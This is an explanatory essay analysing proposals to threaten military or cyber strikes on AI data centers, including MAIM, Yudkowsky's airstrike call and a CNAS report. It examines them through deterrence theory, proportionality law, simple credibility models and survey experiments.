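# Threatening Military Force Against Peaceful Civilian Computing

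## What is being threatened, and why is it called a mismatch?

Since 2025 several strategists have proposed that states, mainly the United States and China, deter dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) projects by threatening to attack the data centers that run them. They worry that one country might build AI so capable that no rival could resist it, or that its builders might lose control of it. The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), has rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is part of the same debate. The OECD logged that report in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

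Deterrent threats are usually meant to prevent invasions or missile attacks. Here the threat is meant to stop a company from running computers in its own country, mostly for paying customers. Critics therefore call it a mismatch. Whether they are right depends partly on what the computers are and partly on distinctions from deterrence theory and law that public debate tends to blur.

### The target

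An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, chips process huge quantities of text and other data, adjusting the numbers a little at a time until the model performs well. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, put the clusters for this work at over 100,000 graphics processors and expect a single run could soon draw a gigawatt, enough to power a city. After training, the model's owner uses similar chips to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference.

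A frontier data center is the building or campus that houses the chips, with its power supply and cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest one it tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average draw of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These data center figures are outside estimates, and Epoch, a research group, expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The hub tracks them from satellite images and public permits, so anyone can find them. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adds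 that companies build data centers as commercial premises without considering military attack, and that guarding them against one would be extremely expensive.

The company that trains a model often does not own the machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, which was once the largest site of its kind, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Training also takes up only part of the computing. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development and serving roughly a billion users, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments, with only a minority going to final training runs. A bomb aimed at one training run would therefore also hit machines used for other work, and much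 of what it hit would belong to someone other than the company training the model.

Some of the rest may have nothing to do with AI. A chip performs the same arithmetic for a drug-discovery model and a targeting system, and cloud companies rent capacity to banks, hospitals, university laboratories and defense ministries on much the same terms. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of strategic competition over AI, lists quantum, biochemical and materials research among the fields that such computing now supports. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract, and that an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

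In March 2026, during a war, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and people in the United Arab Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Five years earlier, an accidental fire at one French data center took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). The Gulf strikes are only partial evidence of what an attack on an AI training campus would do, because the Amazon sites sold general cloud services, whereas a training campus has denser, more specialized chips and probably holds fewer bank records. But a data center's use can change. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

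### "Do not start" and "stop"

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Compellence means using threats to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the second term, and in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguishes the two by timing and initiative. A deterring state sets up its threat and waits, perhaps forever, for the opponent to make the next move. A state trying to compel has to move first, or commit itself irrevocably to moving. It needs a deadline, since without one the opponent can keep putting off compliance. It must also specify how much compliance is enough and convince the opponent that giving way will not bring further demands.

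For an AI project, "Do not begin a training run above this size" requires a rival to do nothing, and the rival can obey without anyone noticing. "Shut down the run you began in March" is a much more complicated demand. The threatening state has to set a deadline, presumably before the run finishes, which may be soon. It also has to specify whether shutting down means pausing the chips or erasing the half-trained model, and who would check. And the rival has to worry that if it complies, the threatening state will demand next month that it dismantle the building.

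Leading AI companies already train models more or less continuously, in buildings they have already paid for, so many threats that their backers call deterrence would in practice be compellence. MAIM's defenders try to keep the threat deterrent by aiming it at something that has not happened yet. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) singles out an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Forbidding such a recursion is a demand not to start, but only while outsiders can tell autonomous research from assisted research, and the shift between them may well be gradual. Schelling illustrates the problem with a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades.

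Deterrent threats can also be divided into denial, which persuades the opponent that the act will fail, and punishment, which persuades it that the act will bring more harm than it is worth. Bombing a data center is denial if it destroys the chips that a training run needs, so that the model never appears. It is punishment if a rival has already finished a forbidden model and the attacker means the loss of an expensive building to hurt, though the model may survive as a copy elsewhere. Mallory, in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a paper for the research organization RAND, prefers denial wherever it is feasible, because punishment depends on continuing to coerce the opponent while denial gives some control over the outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise present MAIM as disruption of the project itself, with no need for retaliation. Critics whom they quote have pointed out a weakness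 of denial here: a state loses about as much by halting its project as by carrying on and being attacked, so it has reason to carry on and hope to escape attack.

A strike meant as denial would have to come early, which raises the question of whether it is preventive or preemptive. A preventive strike is usually defined as one against a threat that may mature later, and a preemptive strike as one against an enemy believed to be about to attack. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, notes that preemptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not. In presenting MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "preventive sabotage" in March 2025, but six months later Hendrycks and Khoja wrote of states acting "preemptively" against projects they see as imminent threats to their survival.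 "Preemptively" is the stronger claim because it implies that an attack is believed to be imminent. Computing is not an attack, so a strike on a training run is preventive on its face unless someone can show that the finished model would be turned on its developer's rivals almost at once.

### Three meanings of "proportionate"

People who call the threat disproportionate may mean any of three things.

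Strategic proportionality is an expectation among states that a response will resemble the provocation in kind and scale. It describes what governments believe about one another, and no court enforces it. Sweijs and Zilincik (2019), in *Cross Domain Deterrence and Hybrid Conflict*, give the example of a nuclear threat against computer espionage, which hardly anyone would believe. They quote Schelling's remark that states tend to reply "in the same currency". Threatening an air strike in response to computing is a cross-domain threat, one that answers an act in one field with action in another, so the response differs in kind from the act.

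Legal proportionality in self-defense limits force to what is needed to halt or repel an attack. If a neighbor's artillery shells a border town, the victim may destroy the guns but may not flatten the neighbor's capital. The rule presupposes an attack, and whether a training run counts as one is disputed.

In the law of war, the rule of proportionality in attack applies to each strike, no matter who started the fighting. It forbids strikes whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose an army keeps copies of its files in five data centers. Destroying one gains the attacker very little, and if the strike also kills people in the homes next door, it is probably unlawful. If the data center also holds civilian servers, lawyers disagree about whether their loss counts as civilian harm. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel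 treat a building that serves both soldiers and civilians as a single military target and do not count the loss of its civilian servers, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would count it.

A single strike can pass one of these tests and fail another. Bombing an isolated, nearly unstaffed training campus at night might cause little civilian harm but still not qualify as self-defense. Most of the mismatch argument concerns the strategic sense. The legal senses matter mainly because they make a threat easier or harder to condemn.

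### The argument and its weak points

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training an AI model is lawful and harms no one directly.
2. States expect a response to match the provocation in kind and scale.
3. A threat of military force against such an activity breaks that expectation, and is therefore less credible, less clear and easier to condemn.
4. So the threat deters poorly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the opening premise, at least for the projects that concern them. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, can be an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it can be proportionate self-defense. They concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, which weakens their case because strategic proportionality depends on what governments believe now. Still, the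 premise depends heavily on the word "directly". The fear is about what the finished model could do, not about harm from the computation itself, and a state that took this fear seriously would not be much reassured that the steps leading up to the model were lawful.

Few people deny that states expect responses to match provocations, but that expectation can change. Sweijs and Zilincik cite the Israeli air strikes of May 2019 on Hamas hackers as a possible sign of changing standards, and they think governments could eventually agree on which responses fit which acts across different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials grasp the stakes. The Hamas case is a poor guide to peaceful computing, since the hackers were already attacking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for avoiding AI catastrophe, better describes present expectations.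 It says that destroying data centers would be a sharp escalation given current relations between the United States and China, and that even sabotage has historically been mostly a wartime practice.

Theorists disagree about how much a threat's credibility depends on its proportionality. Mallory lists proportionality among the things that make a threat credible, and Sweijs and Zilincik agree, adding that signals sent from one field to another are hard to combine into one clear message. Both papers argue from theory and examples, and neither tests the effect of proportionality on its own. Schelling thought that a deterrent trip-wire could threaten damage "out of all proportion to what is being protected", because if the threat works nobody has to carry it out. But he was describing a device that goes off by itself, whereas a leader would have to order an air strike when the time came, against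 a company that has attacked nobody. Schelling also remarked that the act to be deterred is usually the hostile or provocative one, but in this case the response looks hostile.

A disproportionate threat may still deter well, even if its disproportion makes it harder to believe. In a crude model, a state gains *B* by going ahead, suffers *C* if the threat is carried out, and puts the chance of that at *p*. The threat deters when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*. Disproportion lowers *p* but raises *C*, because a disproportionate threat is also a large one. If air strikes would hurt ten times as much as sanctions, they deter better than sanctions unless the rival thinks them less than a tenth as likely. Nuclear deterrence works this way because, as Mueller observes, leaders take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. It is less clear that threatening conventional strikes on data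 centers would work this way. Such strikes are drastic enough to be hard to believe, but they would do far less damage than a nuclear attack, and *B* could be enormous for a government that expects AI to decide who leads the world. Inferring weak deterrence from disproportion is therefore plausible for this kind of threat, but it rests on guesses about *p*, *C* and *B*.

The threat could also fail for reasons unrelated to mismatch. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr judges it not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. Both objections would stand even if every government agreed that building superintelligence was an act of war.

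## Who has proposed force against AI computing, and why?

Mazarr objects that neither superpower could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland. This objection applies to a standoff between the United States and China, but much less to the best-known early call for force against data centers. That call assumed that the great powers had already agreed to stop large training runs and that some other country was building a data center anyway.

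### Air strikes to enforce a ban

On March 29, 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI for about twenty years, explained in TIME that he refused to sign because the letter asked for far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than people using methods similar to current ones. He argued that nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings, and that no one would survive the first serious mistake to learn from it.

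Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. The essay became notorious for his statement that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

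Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later, Yudkowsky replied that he meant a conventional strike, even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. On an earlier podcast, he had imagined a treaty between the United States and China backed by nuclear weapons. Readers commenting on his later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quote that remark, along with his retraction and apology.

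That essay, Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), gives his fullest account of the purpose of this force. He compares it to the force behind tax law, which hardly anyone encounters because everyone knows how to avoid it. He wants force against data centers to be likewise "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". If North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he says the United States and China should demand that it shut the data center down, and destroy it with conventional weapons if it refuses. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but thinks the strike should go ahead despite that risk. In Schelling's terms, the coalition's standing announcement is a deterrent, while the demand to North Korea is compellence because the data center already exists.

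The tax comparison fits a treaty member that cheats better than it fits a country that never joined. A taxpayer lives under the authority of the state that collects the tax, but North Korea would not be under the coalition's authority. The force Yudkowsky calls "lawful" would therefore be lawful against outsiders mainly in the sense that they could predict it. He partly concedes this weakness in the 2023 clarification, where he accepts that most international agreements bind only their signatories and calls an announced intention to strike an outsider "extraordinary". But he cites Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

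Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that the members must announce their intentions early. If several governments sincerely believe that a large Russian cluster could kill their populations, they will attack it even if Russia has promised nuclear retaliation. It would therefore be very dangerous for Russia to think they will back down. Yudkowsky points out that this is true even if the governments are wrong about the cluster, so Russia needs to know how frightened they are.

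The trigger in this scheme is a large cluster built or run outside the agreement, which is a physical condition and comparatively easy to state. The size threshold could be very low. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose banning anyone from holding more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight, and they list cyberattack and sabotage alongside air strikes as ways to deal with a rogue data center. Yudkowsky called the whole proposal a last resort and did not expect any government to adopt it.

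### Sabotage between rivals

MAIM requires neither a treaty nor agreement that superintelligence would kill everyone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI, now leads AI at Meta. The paper begins with a dilemma that any government would face if a rival came close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and hold a tool that no other country could resist. The government is in danger either way, so it has reason to stop the project without first working out how well the rival's engineers can control what they build.

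Members of the same group accompanied the paper with *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* in TIME, which applies the dilemma to a Chinese project on the verge of superintelligence. They think the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to do the same to an American project. They fear that an AI that can do AI research might pull its owner further ahead each month, whereas Soviet scientists matched the first American atomic bomb in about four years.

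Putin is an odd inclusion because the article gives him little chance of reaching superintelligence first. Russia would therefore have little to lose from attacks on its own AI projects and much to gain from attacking everyone else's. A country in that position can join in the threats without being much deterred itself, which makes MAIM less mutual than its name implies.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses. A state starts with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It can then move to covert sabotage, so that the rival's training goes badly and the rival can't be sure why. The next steps are overt cyberattacks, then physical or "kinetic" strikes on data centers and their supporting infrastructure, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. The TIME article, written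 for a general audience, mentions only cyberattacks.

A critic who imagines bombers being sent in response to a training run is describing the upper half of the escalation ladder. The criticism is still fair, because the threat of the higher steps strengthens the lower ones. A company with good backups may not fear a cyberattack much, but its government then has to consider what the attacker will do next.

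In this scheme, every major AI power is supposed to threaten every other, and the threats are meant to deter each of them from making a bid for dominance. Such a bid would trigger a response, in which states would use physical force last. Hendrycks and Khoja later argued that a bid for dominance amounts to aggression, in an attempt to make the response look less like an attack on a peaceful business.

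Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and rivals have strong reasons to do it. Separately, they argue that governments should maintain MAIM and make it more stable. They are inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. The paper's summary describes it as the existing situation, but in the TIME article they write that states will enter it "soon" and that they expect it to "become the default regime". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals, if necessary by striking computing and energy infrastructure. Some of the paper's own language is weaker, stating that states "may threaten" sabotage.

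If states would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project anyway, then publishing an escalation ladder makes an existing danger easier to understand, and advice on how to do it safely is sensible. Otherwise, publishing the ladder creates a threat against civilian industry where there was none before. The public evidence that states would attempt such sabotage is thin, and is mostly an inference from what they could do and ought to fear. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence, though covert sabotage might never become public.

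To maintain MAIM, its proponents advise governments to describe their escalation ladders to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also advise building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on the chips does not kill people nearby. Inspections, perhaps with AI systems that can examine a project without revealing its secrets, would help distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI. The TIME article adds calls for stronger offensive cyber forces, closer surveillance of rival projects, and a clear statement from Washington that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". That wording fits poorly with Hendrycks and Khoja's later insistence that MAIM disrupts a project and does not need retaliation. An official who read only the article could reasonably conclude that MAIM threatens punishment.

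Deterrence is also only one of the strategy's three parts. The others are nonproliferation, which includes tracking AI chips somewhat as governments track uranium, and competitiveness, which includes making more chips outside Taiwan. Under this plan, the United States and China would both keep building powerful AI, but each would give up trying to get so far ahead that the other could not respond.

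### Planning to stop China

*Superpowers and AGI*, which the think tank CNAS published on August 27, 2026, proposes less than its reputation suggests. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama White House. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. He assumes that AGI exists or is about to, without predicting that it will arrive, and calls his account of what the United States and China would then do "informed speculation."

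The report's summary does not mention military strikes. Of its nine recommendations, the relevant one is for the government to run a scenario exercise, a kind of war game, to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. Others include diplomatic channels with China on AI, a technically sophisticated way of tracking progress toward AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS (2026) introduced the report in its September 2 digest as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

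The proposal for strikes appears in the body of the report and came up at an online event that Stokes addressed on September 3. The South China Morning Post covered both the next day. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a hostile account of that story on a Chinese-language news site in Canada, reports that Stokes wants Washington to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and physical force. Physical force includes strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, and preventive strikes before China has one. At the event, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. He compared this to how an earlier generation of officials learned the science of nuclear weapons and used it to develop policy.

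Wilkins (2026) quotes the report in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. According to the report, a "laggard state", the one behind in the race, could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but warns that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed and that planners would have to weigh the risk of general war. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the report's phases allow for either country being ahead, so the same reasoning would apply to China if it were behind.

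Stokes proposes that the government study strikes as one option among several, so headlines saying that a think tank had proposed strikes on China, including the one in the OECD's monitor, go too far. Militaries plan for many wars they never fight. Still, asking the Pentagon what evidence would justify bombing a Chinese data center implies that some evidence could, and it is not surprising that Chinese commentators and at least one American arms analyst objected.

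The proposal is incomplete as a threat, because an exercise held in secret cannot deter China. Stokes describes something closer to a contingency plan, with force available if China nears AGI first. Epoch AI estimates that the United States is now months ahead, but Stokes thinks a surprise breakthrough could reverse that. The decision to use force would therefore depend on which country is ahead as well as on what the technology can do. Yudkowsky's coalition would have to give up large training runs itself, and under MAIM each rival would face the same threat it makes. Stokes, by contrast, does not recommend that the United States hold back in return, and the plan to steal a Chinese AGI makes sense only if Washington wants the technology for itself.

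Some of Stokes's own analysis also counts against the strikes. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since its owner would still have to use it cost-effectively and might fail. He doubts that AGI is the guiding aim of Chinese AI developers, and accepts that it may never be. He also notes that AGI might arrive without any distinct or observable moment, which would leave officials unsure which phase they were in. A government that accepted all this and still carried out the strikes would risk war with a nuclear power to prevent something it might not recognize and whose effects it could not predict. The same doubts apply to MAIM, because one half of its dilemma assumes that a state in control of superintelligence could dominate the rest. The problem is smaller there because superintelligence is a much stronger assumption than AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues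 still need to explain how the capability becomes power.

### What governments have done

No government has publicly adopted a policy of attacking, or threatening to attack, data centers to stop AI development. Even 华侨网, which thinks the CNAS report poisons relations between the United States and China, notes that a think tank's report is not a decision of the American government. Contingency plans are usually secret, so some may exist. In public, the two governments most involved have moved toward talks. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion.

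Iran has struck data centers, but its stated reason was their use in a war already under way. Its Revolutionary Guard said that the Amazon sites it hit in March 2026 supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, The Laconia Daily Sun reported. Iran did not say it was trying to stop anyone from building a more capable AI.

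## Why is force a hard threat to believe when the act is peaceful?

Iran hit the Amazon sites during a war, so it clearly felt threatened. A government that threatens a foreign data center in peacetime has a harder task, because it must convince the owner that it considers the project dangerous enough to bomb even though the project has hurt no one. Simple arithmetic shows why this is difficult.

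### Two conditions

Suppose one state, the threatener, is watching a rival's AI project. It thinks there is a chance *p* that the project will cause it a loss *L*, such as defeat in a later war. A strike would remove a share *e* of that risk, which is less than all of it because the rival may have other data centers or a copy of the half-trained model. Striking also has an expected cost *C*, including the danger that the rival hits back and the fighting spreads. The threatener will strike only if

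*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

The state with the project, the target, puts the chance of a strike at *q*. It expects harm *H* if the strike comes, and it values continuing at *B*. It will stop only if

*q* × *H* > *B*

The second condition is the earlier crude model of deterrence with new letters: *q* replaces the old *p*, and *H* the old *C*.

In invented units, let *L* be 100, *e* 0.5, *C* 5, *H* 10 and *B* 3. The threatener strikes only if *p* is above 10%, because *p* × 50 has to be more than 5. The target stops only if *q* is above 30%, because *q* × 10 has to be more than 3.

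Either condition can hold without the other. A threatener whose *p* is 5% is bluffing, but the bluff works if the target puts *q* at 40%. A threatener whose *p* is 15% is sincere, but a target that puts *q* at 20% will continue the project and be attacked. Yudkowsky had the second case in mind when he worried that Russia might underestimate how frightened other governments were.

If the target knows *L*, *e* and *C*, it can infer that the threatener will strike whenever the threatener's *p* is above 10%. So *q* is the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener's *p* is that high. Suppose the target thinks the threatener's *p* is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12.5%. A fifth of that range lies above 10%, so *q* is 20% and the target carries on. If the target thinks the range runs up to 20%, half of it lies above 10%, so *q* is 50% and the target stops. The target's decision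 changes even though the project and the threatener's actual belief about it are the same in both cases.

An invasion leaves much less doubt about *p*. When tanks cross a border, the loss has begun, and both sides know that *p* is close to 100%. Fighting back is then worth about 50 to the defender, so it would fight even if the war did it 45 in harm instead of 5. The target can infer almost nothing about *p* from a training run, since the chips do much the same work whether the owner wants to sell a coding assistant or overpower its neighbors. The target will probably rely on its own opinion of the project. Engineers who see a 1% chance that anyone will use their model for aggression may find it hard to imagine that officials abroad see 15%. Better intelligence could raise the threatener's *p*, but the target would also have to find out what that intelligence showed.

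A low *p* also makes the decision to strike sensitive to the other variables. At 15%, a strike is worth 7.5, so a *C* of 8 would be enough to rule it out. If backups cut *e* to 0.25, *p* has to be above 20% for a strike to be worthwhile. If instead *C* is 20, *p* has to be above 40%, and if *C* is more than 50, no *p* is high enough. Against a nuclear-armed rival, *C* could easily be that large. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the rival can deter the strikes. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even a cyberattack on an American AI project could carry some nuclear risk, and a missile strike would carry more. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

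*L* and *B* also tend to rise together, because a belief that superintelligence will decide who rules the world raises both. If *B* rises from 3 to 10, even the certainty of a strike will not stop the project. The threat works best when the threatener is alarmed and the target is only mildly interested, but two countries in a race are unlikely to differ in this way.

The condition for the target is a little too strict if a strike would also destroy what the project was going to produce. The target then gets *B* only if no strike comes, so it should stop when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *B*. In the example, this lowers the necessary *q* from 30% to about 23%. But under pure denial the target loses only the project in a strike, so *H* is zero and the critics of MAIM are right that the target never does better by stopping.

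### When the answer comes in another currency

If the target has to guess what the threatener believes, the threatener will want to send a clear signal. One way is to reply "in the same currency," which Schelling called an idiom of military action (*Arms and Influence*, quoted in Manzo 2012, *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*). A response in kind helps an opponent understand the motive behind it and predict the consequences of its own next act. Such a response is also hard to mistake for a coincidence.

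Schelling's example was the American attack on North Vietnamese naval installations in 1964, after the United States reported attacks on its warships in the Gulf of Tonkin. *The Big Fist*, Delmar's hostile review of Schelling's book, quotes his description of the raid as a communication that the North Vietnamese and Chinese would receive "with high fidelity". The war grew much larger anyway, so an opponent can understand a signal and still ignore it.

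Schelling thought states could sometimes depart from the idiom, because breaking a pattern can catch an opponent off balance and show that the state is willing to go further. But the opponent has to recognize the pattern to notice the break. Manzo thinks the idiom was never as coherent in practice as in Schelling's prose, though the Cold War did have a generally accepted ladder from conventional to chemical and biological to nuclear weapons. Manzo found no such shared ladder for attacks on satellites and computer networks.

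In a hypothetical example from Manzo, the United States threatens to destroy an enemy's air defenses if the enemy attacks American reconnaissance satellites. American planners think this is proportionate because, without the satellites, they would have to send reconnaissance aircraft over the enemy's territory, where the air defenses would shoot at them. An enemy that has not followed this reasoning sees a threat to bomb its homeland over an attack in orbit. It may find the threat illogical and therefore not believe it, and if the bombing comes, it may see it as an arbitrary escalation.

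The target of a threat to bomb a data center has to follow a longer chain of reasoning. The training run has to produce a very capable model, the model has to give its owner a military advantage, and the owner has to use that advantage against whoever made the threat. In Manzo's example, the enemy at least knows that it attacked a satellite, whereas the owner of a data center may sincerely think it has done nothing that calls for a response.

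Farrell and Glaser (2018) distinguish two ways a government can choose its response to a cyberattack. It can consider only the damage, or it can also consider norms and the conspicuous lines that other governments expect it to respect, such as the line between computer operations and bombs. A threat to bomb a data center is hard to justify either way, because the damage is only forecast and bombing would cross that line.

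Changing domains does not always ruin a threat, however. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) describes cross-domain deterrence as ancient. Britain's navy long discouraged stronger continental armies from invading. Deterring like with like, such as nuclear war with nuclear weapons, is a special case that happened to dominate the theory. But Britain had an obvious interest in stopping an invasion. For a threat against a data center, the change of domain is probably a smaller problem than the peacefulness of the act, but it makes that problem worse.

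Lindsay and Gartzke also describe a Pentagon working group that met in 2010 to discuss such threats. One of its main worries was that nobody had a history of using the new capabilities or shared norms about which moves were appropriate and proportionate. A move meant to calm a crisis might instead lead the other side to attack first.

Lindsay and Gartzke explain why some weapons make better signals than others by distinguishing "winning", or getting one's way in a fight, from "warning", or making one's intentions clear enough to avoid the fight. Aircraft are good for winning, but they can leave as quickly as they came, so their presence is weak evidence that their owner will use them. Ground troops make a better warning because they are slower and more exposed. American troops in South Korea, for example, help show that the United States would join a war there. Cyber weapons are especially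 poor at warning, because an opponent who learns how an attack works can usually repair the weakness it exploits.

The means that MAIM's proponents have in mind, mostly cyberattacks with missiles or aircraft behind them, are more useful for winning a conflict than for warning a rival. A state can hardly station a brigade beside a rival's data center to show its resolve. It could instead make a public commitment, so that backing down would be embarrassing. If backing down carries a penalty of 2 units in the example, the threatener will strike when *p* is above 6% instead of 10%, and the target has more reason to believe the threat. Without some such penalty, Lindsay and Gartzke note, an honest state and a liar can issue the same warning, so the listener learns nothing from the warning alone. They add that a state cannot threaten credibly before it understands its own options and intentions.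 Stokes advises American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify a strike, which suggests that Washington does not yet understand its own.

Mallory expects that bombing an adversary's command systems in response to an attack on satellites would kill people and look like escalation. Mallory suggests using published doctrine and military exercises to persuade adversaries beforehand that such a response is inevitable, so that they do not see it as escalation. This might work for satellites, where the adversary only has to refrain from shooting. For data centers, it would mean rehearsing attacks on another country's civilian industry in peacetime. The exercises would show determination, but the target might conclude that the threatener was looking for a pretext. Lewis, in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats*, warns more generally that opponents may misinterpret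 deterrent threats or not feel threatened by them.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that for MAIM to hold, governments would have to treat frontier training runs or large data centers as acts of war rather than as normal activity. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their article that states can announce which projects they fear most and refine the list through diplomacy. That would help with *q* if states can find limits clear enough to announce.

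### Experiments on means and effects

Survey experiments offer some evidence on whether the type of provocation matters apart from the damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran the best-known one and published the full paper in 2019. In an earlier summary for Good Authority, a political science site, they describe recruiting almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Each person read about a cyberattack, air strikes or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. The severity also varied, with some versions describing many deaths, heavy financial losses or radiation, so the researchers could compare attacks that did the same harm by different means.

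Among respondents asked about an attack that killed thousands of Americans, 55% were willing to retaliate with air strikes if the attack was conventional, 62% if it was nuclear, and only 42% if it was a cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider concluded that Americans would also see a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive, which would make a threat of one hard to believe.

Researchers are unsure why the means mattered. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, doubt that anyone can identify the attacker, or find an attack without bombs and bullets less frightening. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of retaliation, calls the cause unclear because people have similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism. The finding itself is also in some dispute. In 2017 experiments by Kreps and Debak Das, and by Michael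 Gross, Daphna Canetti and Dana Vashdi, lethal cyberattacks provoked demands for force much like those after conventional attacks.

A 2024 study of alliance commitments varied the response instead. In December 2022 its researchers surveyed 1,424 Americans about a cyberattack on an ally. They randomly varied three details:

- whether the text mentioned a mutual defense commitment
- whether more than a hundred of the ally's people had died
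- whether Russia had attacked Britain or China had attacked Japan

Respondents then rated their support for retaliating by cyberattack and by conventional military force, each on a six-point scale. Both questions included a warning that the aggressor might strike back in the same way.

Average support was 3.37 for cyber retaliation and 3.26 for conventional retaliation, a small but statistically significant difference. Mentioning the commitment and using the scenario with Russia and Britain each raised support for a cyber response, but neither significantly raised support for conventional force. The deaths had no clear effect on support for either response. Among people who knew more about cybersecurity, mentioning the commitment raised support for both kinds of response. This hints that reluctance to cross domains may weaken as a field becomes familiar, although these people may differ from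 others in many ways.

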